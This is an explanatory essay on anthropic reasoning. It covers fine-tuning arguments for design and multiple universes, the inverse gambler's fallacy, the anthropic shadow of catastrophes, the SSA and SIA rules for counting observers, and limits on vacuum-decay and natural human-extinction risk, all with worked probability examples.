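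Suppose a believer would give God a probability of 1% if she knew nothing that implied life was possible. Suppose also that L, the fact that the universe permits life, is 99 times as probable if God exists as if God doesn't. Learning L would then bring her to 50%. But if she was at 50% because of eyes and consciousness, she has already used L, and she can't use it again when a physicist explains fine-tuning to her.

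The physicist may still have told her something new by showing how narrow the life-permitting ranges are. According to Monton, whether this should affect her confidence that God exists depends on what she pretends not to know. Suppose she imagines knowing the form of the laws but not the values of the constants. If she had assumed that a wide range of values would permit life, the narrow range is a surprise and should raise her confidence. If she instead imagines knowing what kinds of particle exist but not what laws they follow, she has already allowed for a vast number of lifeless universes, and details about one set of laws make no difference. Monton finds no rule of rationality that favours either approach, so he thinks either response is reasonable.

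Philosophers have argued separately about what this discovery adds once we know that life exists. In a 2010 paper, Weisberg claimed that it adds nothing to the case for design. White (2011), in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it*, takes Weisberg's charge to be that supporters must assume, without good reason, that a designer would prefer a fine-tuned universe to one that merely contains life. White replies that the argument doesn't need that assumption. To illustrate the dispute with invented numbers, suppose the laws might be either strict, so that few values of the constants permit life, or tolerant, so that many do.

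| | Probability of life with a designer | Probability of life without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strict laws | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Tolerant laws | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If strict and tolerant laws were equally likely beforehand, with or without a designer, the existence of life favours design by a ratio of only about 3.6. Once physicists find that the laws are strict, the ratio for everything we know rises to 900, about 250 times as high. The designer in this example has no preference for strict laws, which supports White. The numbers also fit fairly well with *Weisberg on design* (Bradley 2012), which argues that a life-sustaining universe supports design only given fine-tuning. With tolerant laws, life would favour design by a ratio of just 1.8.

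Sober's objection does not apply to this discovery. People could have existed under tolerant laws, so our existence did not guarantee that we would find strict ones. Even given that we exist, strict laws have a probability of 0.5 under design and about 0.002 under chance.

The factor of 250 depends on two assumptions that a critic could reject. First, a designer who wanted life and could choose the laws might pick tolerant ones, as a safer way to get it. If such a designer would choose strict laws only once in 500 times, the discovery would favour neither design nor chance. Second, someone who already thought that chance would almost never produce life, even under tolerant laws, would replace the 0.5 in the table with a tiny number. The strict laws would then be no surprise, and the factor would fall to about 1, which is close to Monton's position.

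### Two probabilities nobody knows

The prisoner can work out how strong his evidence is because he knows roughly how often marksmen miss by accident and what they do when they mean to spare someone. For the constants, the probability of getting life-permitting values by chance and the probability of getting them by design are both in dispute. Without agreed values for these probabilities, we can say that our existence could be evidence for design, but not how strong the evidence is.

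The probability of getting life-permitting constants by chance depends on which values the constants could have taken. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued in 2001 that logic sets no upper limit on them. If every value from zero to infinity is equally likely, any finite range has a probability of zero. A life-permitting range a trillion times wider would also have a probability of zero, so it would make no difference whether the constants were fine-tuned. Monton answers that a person can have a degree of belief that the universe permits life without first assigning a probability to every possible value. This avoids the mathematical problem, but it allows reasonable people to use very different numbers. According to the Peaceful Science thread, Sober finds the McGrews and Vestrup's objection unconvincing and offers his own way to construct a probability distribution for the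 constants.

The probability under design depends on what a designer would want. Monton mentions the philosopher Jan Narveson's suggestion that God's ways would be too mysterious for us to predict. If so, a life-permitting universe may be no more likely with God than without, which would make the second ratio in the formula about 1 even though Sober's objection fails. *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument* (Boyce 2026) addresses a related problem. Sceptical theists respond to the existence of evil by saying that we have little insight into what God is likely to do, but standard versions of the fine-tuning argument require that insight. As his title indicates, Boyce thinks they can still accept the argument.

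What a designer would want also affects how we should interpret the actual values. Adams thinks the universe could have been more favourable to life, for example with a slightly stronger strong force and slightly weaker gravity. If he is right, that is evidence against a designer who wanted as much life as possible. This evidence counts even if we follow Sober and hold our existence fixed, because observers could also have existed in a more favourable universe.

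## Whether one lucky case is evidence of many attempts

Some people explain life-permitting constants without a designer by supposing that there are a great many universes with different constants, so that at least one was likely to permit life. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that this reasoning repeats a mistake people make about dice.

### A double six and the rolls nobody saw

A gambler who thinks a double six is due because none has come up for a while commits the gambler's fallacy. *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) describes the same error in reverse, in which a visitor walks into a room just before someone rolls a pair of dice, sees a double six, and concludes that the players have probably rolled many times.

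Suppose the players roll either once or 36 times in an evening. The roll that the visitor watches has a probability of 1/36, or 0.028, of being a double six in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she learns nothing about how many rolls there were. She goes wrong if she replaces what she saw with the weaker statement that some roll that evening was a double six. The probability of that is 0.028 with one roll and 1 − (35/36)³⁶, or 0.64, with 36 rolls, a ratio of about 23. If she began by thinking the two numbers of rolls equally likely, she would wrongly end up 96% sure that there were 36.

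Now suppose she waits in another room, and a friend who watches every roll fetches her only if a double six comes up. The probability that he fetches her is 0.028 with one roll and 0.64 with 36, so the ratio of 23 is now correct, although she sees the same dice on the table as before.

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, credits a version of the second story to P. J. McGrath and uses it to dispute Hacking's view that the visitor's inference failed because her evidence was about one specific roll. The visitor whom the friend fetches also sees one specific roll, yet her inference is sound. Bradley concludes that whether the inference is sound depends on the procedure that led the visitor to that roll.

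He gives a simpler example with an urn. A coin toss decides whether the urn holds one ball or two, and further tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. If someone opens a hole that only a small ball fits through, a small ball comes out with probability 1/2 when there is one ball and 3/4 when there are two, so seeing a small ball come out is evidence that the urn held two. If the hole is wide enough for either size and one ball comes out at random, the probability that it is small is 1/2 in both cases.

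For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability b, where any success would reach the observer, the likelihood ratio for n attempts over one is

[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / b.

This ratio can never exceed n or 1/b. A million rolls instead of 36 would raise the visitor's ratio only from 23 to 36, because the probability of a double six is 1/36. If b is one in a billion, a success favours a million attempts over one by a ratio of almost a million.

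### This universe and some universe

If universes are like the rolls the friend watched, life-permitting constants are strong evidence for many universes, because such constants are so improbable in any one universe. Roger White argued in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000) that our universe is more like the single roll the visitor walked in on. More universes make it more probable that some universe permits life, but not that this one does, since its constants are independent of what happens elsewhere. Philosophers call this the "this universe" objection.

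White relies on the requirement of total evidence, the rule that people should judge a hypothesis by all the relevant evidence they have. We know that this universe permits life, so we may not reason only from the weaker fact that some universe does. Hacking's visitor broke the same rule when she replaced "this roll" with "some roll". Schurz (2025) writes in *The requirement of total evidence* that when the hypothesis is a prediction about a single case, the rule coincides with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of placing the case in the narrowest relevant reference class for which we have evidence. Schurz adds that we can leave out irrelevant evidence, because it doesn't change the probability.

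White answered the story in which someone fetches the observer with two cases. In the first, an unspecified number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and someone will wake Jane if any of them rolls a double six. White agrees that when Jane wakes, she has evidence of several players. In the second, there may be many sleepers, each with a partner who rolls once, and a sleeper wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Jane's chance of waking is 1/36 whether she is the only sleeper or one of a million, so waking gives her no evidence about the others.

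White thinks we are in the second Jane's position. Other universes would help explain our observation only if they made it more likely that we would exist to make it, and he sees no reason to believe they do. He writes that we were not "disembodied spirits, waiting for some big bang" to produce a suitable home.

### A fish called Asha

Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, accepts that we would not have existed in another universe but argues against the requirement of total evidence. When a double six wakes Jane in White's first case, she can call the player who rolled it Asha. The probability that Asha would roll a double six was 1/36 however many others were playing. If Jane has to use this more specific fact, she loses her evidence for several players just by inventing a name, which is absurd.

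Epstein's second example reuses Kotzen's question of whether most fish in a lake are large or small. This time the net can hold both sizes, so catching a large fish is evidence that most are large. But you also caught a particular fish, Asha, and you were no more likely to catch her in one kind of lake than in the other.

He concludes that we should describe an outcome only in terms that were available before it happened. Scientists follow a similar rule, called predesignation, when they fix their hypotheses before looking at the data. Nobody had Asha in mind before the catch, so the evidence is that you caught a large fish. Likewise, nobody had this universe or its inhabitants in mind before it began, so the evidence is that someone observes a life-permitting universe, which is more probable if there are many universes. White's second Jane, however, knew who she was before she fell asleep,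 so she has to use the fact that she in particular woke up.

Paul Draper replies in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) that, on at least one very natural reading of the requirement, neither example is a real exception to it. We can see how this could be true of the fish by numbering them. Suppose the lake holds 100 fish, either 90 large and 10 small or the reverse, and someone tagged them from 1 to 100 without regard to size. You catch number 37, and it is large. The probability of that is 1/100 × 0.9 if 90 of the fish are large and 1/100 × 0.1 if only 10 are. The ratio is 9, the same as for "I caught a large fish", because the 1/100 cancels. Epstein gets a ratio of 1 by treating Asha's size as settled before the catch, although the fisher learned it only by catching her.

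Tags also work for the first Jane. Suppose the hall has 36 numbered seats, and either 36 players fill them or a single player picks one at random. The person who wakes Jane names the seat of a player who rolled a double six, choosing at random if there were several. The probability that Jane hears seat 7 named is 0.64/36 with a full hall and 0.028/36 with one player, so the ratio is still 23. Jane gets the same ratio from the most specific evidence, provided she also counts the probability that this player was there and that his roll was the one she heard about.

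The requirement of total evidence therefore seems safe, but it doesn't establish White's conclusion. *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (Draper, Draper and Pust, 2007) uses an analysis of total evidence to defend his objection. But the specific evidence gives a ratio of 23 for one Jane and 1 for the other, and the requirement doesn't determine which Jane we resemble.

Suppose the sleepers in White's second case are fertilised eggs, and each egg develops only if its partner rolls a double six. A woman who grew from one of them did not know beforehand who she was, so under Epstein's own rule her existence is evidence of many eggs. Yet under the same rule Jane, with the same odds and the same partner, gets no evidence about other sleepers. It is hard to see why Jane's having been awake the day before should make that difference.

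### Whether another universe would have done

Bradley defends the inference by arguing that we could have existed in another universe. To exist, a person might need a planet with water and a species with a certain history, or perhaps the particular matter in her brain. Any of these could have occurred in another universe. The chance of her existing in any given universe is small, but each additional universe raises the chance that she exists somewhere.

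White points out that two universes could be alike in every respect, and we could not live in both, so having the right properties can't be enough to make a universe ours. Bradley grants this but says he needs only that whatever is enough for us to exist could have occurred elsewhere. Other philosophers side with Bradley. In *Fine‐Tuning, Multiple Universes, and the “This Universe” Objection* (2003), Manson and Thrush see no good reason to stop reasoning as if we could have lived in another universe. Cory Juhl doesn't either. In *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005), he agrees that Hacking identified a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it.

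Epstein answers that even if Asha could in principle have had other parents, no fish outside her family line had any realistic chance of producing her, so adding such fish to the lake doesn't make her presence more likely. He thinks the same holds for us and other universes.

The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that chance. Let f be the chance that another universe would produce you, divided by the chance that this one would. As long as both chances are tiny, the likelihood ratio for n universes over one is about 1 + (n − 1)f. With a million universes and f equal to 1, the ratio is a million. With f at one in a billion, it is 1.001. Bradley's argument therefore requires every universe to have had much the same tiny chance of containing us, not merely some chance. He does hold that we can't take our presence in this one for granted. SIA, the rule of treating your existence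 as evidence for hypotheses with more observers like you, would support him, but philosophers dispute the rule.

Bradley also has an argument for people who insist that we could have existed only in this universe. He says that this universe is more likely to exist if there are more universes. Suppose, for example, that a clinic has 36 frozen fertilised eggs, each with a 1/36 chance of growing into a child if the doctors thaw it. They thaw either one egg or all 36, and then lose the records. A woman who grew from one of the eggs wants to know which they did.

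| How the doctors would pick a single egg | Chance that she exists if they thaw one | Chance if they thaw all 36 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would take hers, which was first in the queue | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1 |
| They would draw one at random | 1/1,296 | 1/36 | 36 |

She could only have come from her own egg in either case. But if the doctors would otherwise have thawed a single egg at random, she has strong evidence that they thawed them all, because thawing only one would probably have left hers in the freezer.

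All of this evidence comes from the doctors having thawed her egg. The egg's 1/36 chance of growing is the same on both hypotheses, so it cancels. Bradley accepts the parallel result for universes, which is that this universe's existence supports many universes and its life-permitting constants add no further support. This changes the argument considerably, because it would work just as well if every possible set of constants permitted life. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler’s Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, notes that White could reply that the constants were what we set out to explain.

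The clinic had a freezer with 36 real eggs, but no one has evidence of a stock of possible universes from which a lone universe would have been drawn at random. White and Epstein both find such a draw implausible, and without it there is little reason to apply the second row of the table to universes.

### Planets and ancestors

Earth also looks fine-tuned, since life needed a planet of the right size at the right distance from the sun. Hardly anyone finds this mysterious, because there are a great many planets and we had to be on one that could support us. Manson and Thrush consider the objection that the existence of other planets doesn't explain why this one is suitable, and dismiss it as clearly "no good". If the objection fails for planets, one might expect the matching objection about universes to fail too.

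Friederich doubts that the comparison settles anything. Astronomers have found other planets, so nobody has to infer them from Earth's good fortune. If people lived under permanent cloud and had never seen the sky, one of them could argue that their comfortable planet must be one of many. Another could attribute its comfort to sheer luck and accuse the first of the inverse gambler's fallacy. Friederich thinks the second position would be coherent, though perhaps not compelling.

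He finds the same pattern in our ancestry. We pick out our ancestors because they left descendants. Every one of them over the last 500 million years survived long enough to reproduce, which looks extremely lucky. Whether or not we call the line lucky, we know from biology that these animals had many siblings and cousins that left no descendants.

Friederich also compares Bradley's urn with an analogy from Klaas Landsman, who sides with White. Landsman imagines many urns with one ball in each, and an observer who can draw from only one of them. Bradley's analogy fits if we could have lived in another universe, and otherwise Landsman's does. Friederich suggests that established standards of rationality may not determine which we should use. If they don't, there is no determinate answer to whether the inference to many universes is fallacious. Saad, in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident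 that Other Universes Exist*, defends the inference against White by distinguishing ideal from non-ideal evidential support, though he says that the simple model he starts with misses some important features of our situation.

Friederich's view seems the most reasonable for universes. We know how the friend chose when to fetch the visitor, but we don't know what determined that we would be in this universe. Independent evidence of other universes would make the dispute much less important. In some theories, other universes could have collided with ours and left traces that astronomers might detect.

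### A test for a lone success

For more ordinary cases, the test is whether the observer would now be looking at another attempt if this one had failed and that one had succeeded. The visitor whom the friend fetched passes this test. The visitor who walked in at random would have seen a failed roll, and White's second Jane would have stayed asleep, so neither passes. When an observer passes, the formula with b and n gives the strength of the evidence, where n counts only the attempts whose success would have reached this observer.

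When the answer is no, it also matters whether this attempt would have taken place if there had been only one. If it would have, its success gives no evidence about other attempts. If a single attempt would probably have been a different one, as with the random draw at the clinic, the fact that this one took place is evidence of many.

Suppose an investment firm writes to you about one of its funds, which has beaten the market five years in a row. A fund with no skill does this about once in 32 tries. You want to know whether the firm started one such fund or 32. It would have written about whichever fund had the winning streak, so you are about 20 times as likely to get this letter if it started 32. Now suppose a woman's employer put her pension into the firm's first fund on the day it opened, and she has watched the same five good years. She would have watched that fund however it did,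 so what she saw is just as likely with one fund as with 32. If the firm's 32 funds all held the same shares, they would have succeeded or failed together, and your letter would also be no evidence of how many there were.

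## Catastrophes that would have left no observers

Geologists estimate how often asteroids strike and giant volcanoes erupt by counting the traces of past events. Their counts could not include an event that wiped out our ancestors, because nobody would be here to count it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to this set of undiscoverable catastrophes and argued that, because of it, the historical record understates the risk of events that could end humanity.

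They start from a toy model that Ćirković had already published as *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In some stretch of the past, a catastrophe happens with probability p, and our ancestors survive it with probability q. We are here, so either it did not happen or it happened and spared them. The probability that it happened, given that we exist, is

pq / (1 − p + pq).

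Ćirković and colleagues use the example of one eruption in a million years on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago. They set p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, for which the formula gives 1/11, or about 9%. They conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times that estimate. The factor grows without limit as q approaches zero. For events certain to extinguish humanity, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

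Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares. As a possible illustration, they plot the known impact craters by size and age. The corner for large, recent craters is empty, and the only clear outlier is Chicxulub, the crater from an impact 65 million years ago. But we would see the same gap if large impacts were rare. In *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who replotted the craters saw only a faint sign of a shadow. Others suggested looking at the Moon and Mars, since an impact there would not have removed any human observers. Ćirković and colleagues had considered the Moon, but they thought that geologists could not yet date enough of its craters, and most of the large ones come from an exceptional bombardment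 about four billion years ago. They accept that searching the sky for asteroids is now a better guide to the impact risk than counting craters.

### A hundred generations of volcanoes

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He extends the toy model to a long series of generations. Before each generation, there is a fixed chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has some chance of ending life on Earth. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to use the geological record to estimate how often they happen.

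Suppose the chance of an eruption is 10% per generation and life survives one eruption in ten. Life then survives each generation with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, of which only 0.01 comes from generations with an eruption. In histories where life is still going, eruptions have therefore occurred in about 1.1% of generations, a ninth of the true rate. This effect, which Ćirković and colleagues describe, is real, but only about 8 histories in 100,000 last for 100 generations (0.91¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00008).

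Jack looks back over 100 generations and finds traces of one eruption. That is about what a survivor should expect if the true rate is 10%, and also about what anyone would expect if it is 1%. The table compares the two cases.

| | If the rate is 1% | If the rate is 10% | Likelihood ratio, 1% over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 100 generations | 0.405 | 0.00008 | 5,050 |
| The record shows one eruption, given survival | 0.091 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
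| Both | 0.037 | 0.00003 | 1,250 |
| One eruption in 100 generations, fatal or not | 0.370 | 0.0003 | 1,250 |

If Jack takes his survival as given, the single eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But surviving for 100 generations favours the lower rate by about 5,050 to 1, and together the two favour the lower rate by 1,250 to 1. He would get the same figure by counting eruptions and ignoring the fact that they could kill.

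The two effects always cancel in this model. Once Jack knows that there was one eruption, the chance that life survived it is 0.1, whichever rate is correct. With three eruptions, it would be 0.001 at either rate. The rate affects the chance of survival only through the number of eruptions, which Jack already knows.

Thomas finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to decipher, but he explains where the 5.5 comes from. Someone who knew that the chance of an eruption was 50% per period should expect a surviving history to show eruptions in about 9% of periods. Finding eruptions in 9% of periods does not justify putting the chance at 50%, because that inference ignores how improbable a long survival would have been at the higher rate. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect.

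Thomas's reply covers even eruptions that are always fatal. In that case, Jack knows without looking at any rocks that there have been none, and Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that they are rare. Thomas compares him to someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row and concludes that its chance of landing heads is close to zero.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had raised an early form of this objection. The case for the shadow relies on running history many times at one fixed rate and asking what the survivors would find. Jack doesn't know the rate, so the commenter suggested drawing a new one from the prior for each run. Suppose we run a million histories, half at a 1% eruption rate and half at 10%. After 100 generations, about 18,500 of the 1% histories contain people who find exactly one past eruption, as do about 15 of the 10% histories. The people in those 15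 will badly underestimate their danger, but someone who finds one eruption and has no other information is very unlikely to be among them.

If the million histories are instead a million planets, survivorship bias does affect estimates of the rate for planets in general. The average eruption rate over all the planets is 5.5%. Nearly all the inhabited ones are quiet, so their people will estimate about 1%, which is right for their own planet but much too low for planets in general. In 2007, Ćirković was mostly concerned with this general rate. He argued that we can't tell from Earth's record whether our planet has had an unusually calm history, and he recommended studying other planetary systems. Tau Ceti, a nearby star like the sun, may have about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it as the sun does. Thomas's argument doesn't contradict Ćirković's conclusion, because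 Thomas defends the record only as a guide to the rate on Earth.

### The barking dog, the Martian and the two guns

Someone could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that Jack can use the first row of the table. He could never have found that life had died out, so perhaps his survival should not count as a discovery. Thomas responds by moving from an ordinary coin to Jack's case in small steps, asking at each step whether anything relevant has changed.

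Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. Each time it does, there is a known chance that his dog will bark. The dog never barks. Her silence is evidence that there were few heads, but Jacob has counted the heads, so it adds no information about the coin. He should estimate the chance of heads from the frequency he observed. In this analogy, heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents an eruption that ends life.

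Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the Earth. She learns how often eruptions have happened on Earth and that none was fatal. Her position differs from Jacob's in one way that might matter, because eruptions, unlike coin tosses at home, affect how many people ever live. Thomas sees no good reason for this to change her estimate, though some rules for reasoning about one's own existence imply that it should.

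The last step is to show that if Jill should trust the record, so should Jack. Jill would have been there to see a dead Earth but Jack would not, much like the guard and the prisoner at the firing squad. Thomas supposes that they pool what they know. Both then know the whole history of the Earth and that Jack and Jill exist, and each knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only thing they can't share is which of the two they are. Given everything else, "I am Jack" has a probability of one half whether eruptions are common or rare, so learning it can't change Jack's estimate of how common they are.

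This argument is convincing as long as Jill was always going to study the Earth. If she had searched many planets for one that still had people on it, the survival of the one she found would tell her very little. Thomas describes a similar search, in which David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. David learns little or nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were fairly unhealthy.

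Toby Crisford's forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds the same cancellation in a hypothetical example where catastrophes may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, so they can ignore its colour and estimate the risk from their record of past catastrophes. Crisford then asks what could make extinction different from a green sky. One possible answer, similar to Sober's, is to take our own existence for granted.

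To test that answer, he has a player pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. The player points the gun at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. If his survival isn't evidence about the gun, he still has no idea which one he is holding, and he should be indifferent between keeping it and switching for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about once in 1,000. Jonas Moss, who had defended the other side in the comments, conceded that it looked incoherent to take survival for granted when estimating the risk but not when deciding what to do.

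### Two rules for counting observers

Jill's case left open whether it matters that eruptions change the number of people who ever live. Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which would have supported Bradley, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers like you.

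Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a building with ten numbered rooms. If it lands heads, she creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, she creates ten people, one in each room. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, and later you see that your door is numbered 1.

| | Probability of tails on waking | Probability of tails once you know you are in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 9% |
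| SIA | 91% | 50% |

Under SSA, waking is no evidence about the coin, because someone would have woken either way. Finding yourself in room 1 then favours heads by 10 to 1, since everyone is in room 1 after heads but only one person in ten is after tails. Under SIA, waking favours tails by 10 to 1, because tails creates ten times as many people who could be you, and finding yourself in room 1 then cancels this exactly.

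Both rules have an awkward consequence. Under SSA, the person in room 1 should be 91% sure that the coin landed heads, even though she would have existed either way. The same reasoning leads to the doomsday argument, which treats our early place among all the humans who might ever live as evidence that there will not be many more.

Nick Bostrom argues against SIA with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they plan an experiment to decide between the theories, the philosopher tells them not to bother, because their own existence already makes the larger universe a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd, but the same reasoning, applied to smaller numbers, produces the 91% in the table.

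SSA also requires a choice about who belongs in the reference class. Suppose that after heads the other nine rooms hold intelligent robots. If robots count, there are ten observers either way, with one in room 1, and the probability of tails stays at 50%. If they don't, it falls to 9% as before. SSA doesn't specify whether to count them. SIA gives 50% in both cases, because counting the robots raises the number of observers after heads by the same factor that it lowers the chance of being in room 1. A third approach, full indexical conditioning, avoids choosing a class by having each observer use everything she knows about herself.

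Thomas does not rely on SIA. He holds that in ordinary situations people should match their confidence to the known chances, so the person in room 1 should say 50%. He finds it bizarre to ask what she should think before she has any idea who or where she is, and he doesn't want everyday reasoning about coins to depend on the answer. His position is reasonable, though he acknowledges that it is one of the points his critics are likely to dispute.

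### A million Earths

These rules start to matter for volcanoes when there are enough inhabited planets that some will survive on any hypothesis. Suppose a million planets have the same unknown eruption rate, each has one person per generation, and nothing else causes extinction. If the rate is 1%, about 405,000 planets still have someone in generation 100, and 37,000 of those people find exactly one past eruption. If the rate is 10%, about 80 planets still have someone, and 30 of those people find exactly one.

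| Rule | What one eruption in 100 generations supports |
|---|---|
| SIA | 1% over 10%, by 1,250 to 1 |
| SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | 1% over 10%, by 115 to 1 |
| SSA, counting only people in generation 100 | 10% over 1%, by 4 to 1 |

With SIA, the evidence is as strong as it was for a single planet. SSA with the widest reference class weakens it, because about eleven times as many people live in total at the lower rate, so a randomly chosen person is less likely to be this particular one. Crisford describes this as the naive estimate combined with the doomsday argument.

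The anthropic shadow returns only with the narrowest reference class. With a million planets, there will be someone in generation 100 whatever the catastrophe rate, so survival is no evidence about the rate, and the only evidence left is the record, conditional on survival. If Earth were the only inhabited planet, even the narrowest class would not bring back the shadow, because at a rate of 10% there would almost certainly be nobody in generation 100 to sample.

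Crisford thinks the narrow class is arbitrary and hard to define outside a toy model. It would have to contain all observers, including aliens, at the same point in history as us. That point could be 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after someone first used language. He adds that Bostrom himself proposed that the conclusions of such arguments should not depend much on the choice of reference class. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument partly because it fails this test, and the anthropic shadow fails it too.

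Using the narrow class amounts to supposing that somebody searched planet by planet until they found one with people in generation 100, then made us those people, which would put us in the position of David's centenarians. Roger White denied that anything like this happened with universes, and it is no more plausible for planets. If our ancestors had died out, it is natural to say that we would not have existed, whatever happened on other planets. On that view, Earth's survival keeps its full weight as evidence however large the universe is. SIA gives the same result for a different reason, so I think the case against the shadow is strong, but someone committed to SSA and a narrow class can consistently reject it.

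### The date of the Earth's formation

Another approach is to look for evidence that our survival could not have filtered. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried this in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* for events that would destroy or sterilise a whole planet. They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that such events are rare, because even if they sterilised the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves somewhere that had so far escaped them.

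At that rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is e⁻⁴⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and it would take roughly 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ planets for us to expect one to last that long. Thomas would count this as overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis. Tegmark and Bostrom set it aside and looked for a limit that did not depend on it.

For most kinds of disaster, other astronomical bodies can provide evidence. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into exotic matter in the last 4.6 billion years. We know this because astronomers would notice the effect on the other planets' orbits. We could have existed even if Neptune had been destroyed, unless whatever destroyed it would also have destroyed us.

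This check does not work for vacuum decay. Physicists have considered that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a bubble of lower-energy space could form somewhere and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody would see it coming, so everything we can see must have been spared, however common such bubbles are.

Tegmark and Bostrom's solution is to use the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay is frequent, a region of space that has remained intact for long enough to produce a planet late in the history of the universe is much rarer than one that produced a planet early. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at time t after the Big Bang, and let τ be the average time before a region is destroyed. The probability that observers find their planet formed at time t is then proportional to

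f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

The time that observers take to evolve does not affect the comparison, because it reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 450 times as likely to last for the first 3 billion years as for the first 9.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of f(t) from simulations, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99% and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

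The physicist Adrian Kent objected, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that the factor e^(−t/τ) is wrong for most catastrophes. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a late planet has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as an early one, so we can't infer the rate from the formation date. Kent is right. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for finding loopholes and use the formation date for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet had formed in it.

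They also used their limit to reassure people about particle accelerators. They argued that natural collisions in space would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as experiments would, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. Kent replied that the physicists who calculated the figure of 1,000 had put it at only 10 under their most cautious assumptions. He also questioned whether even one in a trillion is "reassuringly small" when the loss would include all future generations.

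Thomas makes a different objection, that the method discards good evidence. It takes the existence of observers as given and uses only the additional evidence from the Earth's late formation. If we also count as evidence that vacuum decay has not reached us in 13.7 billion years, the probability of our evidence is proportional to e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and the date of formation makes no further difference. The same 95% standard then rules out values of τ below about 4.5 billion years. This limit is nearly twice as strong as the one obtained by correcting for a selection effect that Thomas thinks is absent.

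### How long humans have lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long our species has survived to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes, including those nobody has thought of. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They compared this probability at different values of μ with its value at a baseline rate of one in 100 million a year. The table shows the annual risk at which the probability of surviving that long falls to a tenth, or to a millionth, of its value at the baseline rate.

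| Survival so far | A tenth as probable | A millionth as probable |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Both limits rest on likelihood ratios, so a strong prior could still outweigh the evidence for the second, but the ratio supporting the first is about a million to one, which would overcome most priors.

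Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the anthropic shadow could undermine their result. Humans can examine their own track record only after they have developed language, writing and science, a stage the paper calls "observerhood". If reaching it always takes a long time, any species that examines its past will find that it has survived for a long time. They recalculated the limits assuming that observerhood was guaranteed, using four models of how it comes about: a single chance step, a step that becomes more likely with time, several chance steps in a row, and a fixed waiting time.

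With a single chance step, the limits change little, however slow the step is. The limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to at most about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and observerhood typically took a million, almost every species would die out before it could study its past. The few that succeeded would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so they would not have a 200,000-year history like ours.

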